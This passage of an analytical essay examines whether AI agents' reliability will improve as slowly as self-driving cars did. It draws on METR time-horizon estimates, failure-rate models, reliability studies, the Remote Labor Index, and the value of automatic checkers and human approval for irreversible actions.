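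| Success required | Constant rate | Falling rate (Weibull) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 1.6 minutes |

The curves agree fairly well down to 80% and then separate widely. Hamilton could not tell from METR's data which was right, because the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted another seven better. Distinguishing them at a failure rate of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's older test suite had 228. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

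The falling rate may be partly an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's curve compares different tasks, so it mixes changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 50% chance in each hour of another. If half the tasks are of each kind, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. By the fifth hour, most attempts at the harder kind have already failed, and only about 13% of the remaining attempts fail in that hour. The overall rate has more than halved, although the risk in each kind of task stayed the same. The paper's remedy is to run the same agent on the same task many times.

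OpenAI's estimates of agents' work for its own staff also don't fit a constant failure rate. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the task length would square the first figure, giving 21%. The March figures, 23% and 13%, show the same pattern. This could mean that agents recover from mistakes, or that staff give them easier kinds of long tasks.

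Two studies found that agents' failure rates rise during a task rather than staying constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to fail as they went on, and that success could collapse within 16 steps when they directed themselves. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%. The paper suggests that an agent tends to stick to a wrong hypothesis once it has formed one, so its errors compound like those of a car drifting off course.

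Qwen3 wasn't typical, however. The ten models' average fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones, and stayed near 51% on the longest. A constant rate would have predicted roughly 34% on the long tasks, so it underestimated the group's average, although it overestimated Qwen3. It is still a convenient first estimate, but the 23-minute figure isn't reliable enough to plan around.

### What the horizon itself measures

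The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 older tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The constant-rate estimates for 99% and 99.9% both fall in this range, so the tenfold difference between them may mean little in practice.

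The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of those tasks, METR had no usable timing from a human attempt and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is much better established than the horizons themselves.

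Agents appear to handle shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work.

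### Reliability measured directly

An agent's average success rate omits much of what matters for safety, such as whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents could each score 80% on a set of 100 tasks. One might always complete the same 80 and fail the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it does well, but it could never be sure that the second would complete a given task.

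Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such differences for 14 models on two benchmarks. Their twelve measures cover four properties: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes to a task, whether its failures are predictable, and how bad its worst errors are. The team borrowed ideas from nuclear and aviation safety, according to *New Paper*, a post by team members on the AI as Normal Technology blog. Reliability had improved only modestly over nearly two years of rapid progress in capability.

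This is the best direct evidence for Karpathy's view, because self-driving cars also became more capable while rare failures kept them from driving without supervision. But the study appeared in February 2026, before the models with 27-hour horizons, and its two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do. A product can also be useful despite slow progress in reliability if its users can tolerate the failures.

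Scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that agents' usefulness can grow quickly. The benchmark gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

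A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is far faster than anything in the history of driving, and the projects are closer to ordinary paid work than most benchmarks. But Karpathy's claim is about progress beyond about 90% reliability, and agents succeed on only 41% of projects, so the index has not yet tested it. Driving also made fast early progress, with ALVINN moving from a campus path to public roads within a few years. An agent that fails on 59% of projects can still save a client money if spotting the failures costs little.

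### Verifiable and open-ended work

Driving is hard to score automatically, and agents have progressed fastest where scoring is easy. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, which a program can supply for much mathematics and code. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have done so on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's tasks were self-contained and easy to verify, while much real work is neither.

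Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Driving offers some support for this view, since Waymo's expansion has depended on regulators, mapping and emergency services as well as software.

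Some of METR's newest tests depend on judgement. In one, agents designed new tests of AI, but the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Agents are therefore improving at open-ended work too, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends there to remain hard to establish.

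The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Ease of checking can't fully explain these differences, because code is usually easier to test than a report. Code for serving models has to work with a large existing system, while a reader may accept a report that is merely good enough.

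### What a checker is worth

Unlike a self-driving car, an agent doing digital work can try something on a copy, test the result, and discard it and start again. It also usually has hours rather than a fraction of a second to act. If a program can tell good results from bad ones, the agent can succeed with several fewer nines of reliability per attempt than a car needs.

Take the agent with a 50% chance on a 27-hour task. If its attempts are independent and a perfect checker examines each one, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

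1 − 0.5ⁿ.

Seven attempts give 99.2% and ten give 99.9%. Under Ord's constant rate, the agent alone could reach 99% only on 23-minute tasks. With the checker and seven attempts, it can reach 99% on 27-hour tasks. Computer-checked proofs come close to this ideal, because a proof checker rejects any argument with a gap, however many failed attempts came before. People then only have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

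The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. An average of 50% could also mean that the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, in which case a hundred attempts at a task are no better than one. This is why Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency matters, and why repeated runs of the same task are more informative than another point on METR's curve.

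An agent can't become fully reliable by retrying if its checker is imperfect. Suppose half of an agent's programs are correct, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 5% of the faulty ones. Then 50% of attempts are correct and pass, while 2.5% are faulty and pass. If the agent keeps trying until a program passes, about one accepted program in 21 will be faulty, and allowing more attempts won't reduce that share. Human checkers also accept some faulty work, and they cost more. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

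Developers can also test agents far more easily than cars, but there are limits. Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, by the method RAND used for miles, takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Agents could attempt 3,000 tasks in parallel within days. But if each were a different 27-hour job and METR timed one person on each, the human work alone would take 81,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Repeating a few tasks thousands of times is easier, but it doesn't reveal much about the long tail.

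### Which agent work resembles driving

"Agent" covers work with very different properties, so driving's history is a better guide to some of it than to the rest.

| Kind of work | Check before the result counts | Can someone undo a mistake? | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, code with thorough tests | Automatic | Yes, by discarding it | Very low |
| Reports, analysis, freelance projects | A person reads or tries the result | Usually, until someone acts on it | Low |
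| Choosing research directions, designing tests | Little; the outcome may take months | Yes, but the lost time is gone | High in variety, low in danger |
| Changes to live software | Tests cover part of it | Often, but some harm comes first | Moderate to high |
| Payments, deletions, messages sent without approval | None | Often not | High |

In the first two rows, agents are already useful at success rates that would be far too low for a car, so the march of nines is a poor forecast. Research judgement is varied like driving and hard to score, but it isn't dangerous in the way driving is. Progress there will probably be slow and uneven, without the kind of accident that halted Cruise.

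Karpathy's warning applies best to the last two rows. A faulty change to a live system can expose customers' data before anyone notices, and restoring the old version doesn't make the data private again. If many companies use the same model, they may all have the same fault on the same day, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. An agent still has more time to act than a car in traffic, since it can nearly always wait before it sends a payment.

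Companies can therefore limit an agent's task much as Waymo limits where its cars drive. They can let the agent work freely on copies, cap what it may spend, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Such limits make the last row of the table more like the second, but they take up the employee's time. An agent that also has to decide when to ask needs to recognise when it is likely to fail. The team behind the reliability study told the US government, in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, that current agents can't do this. Koopman had described the same problem in self-driving cars.
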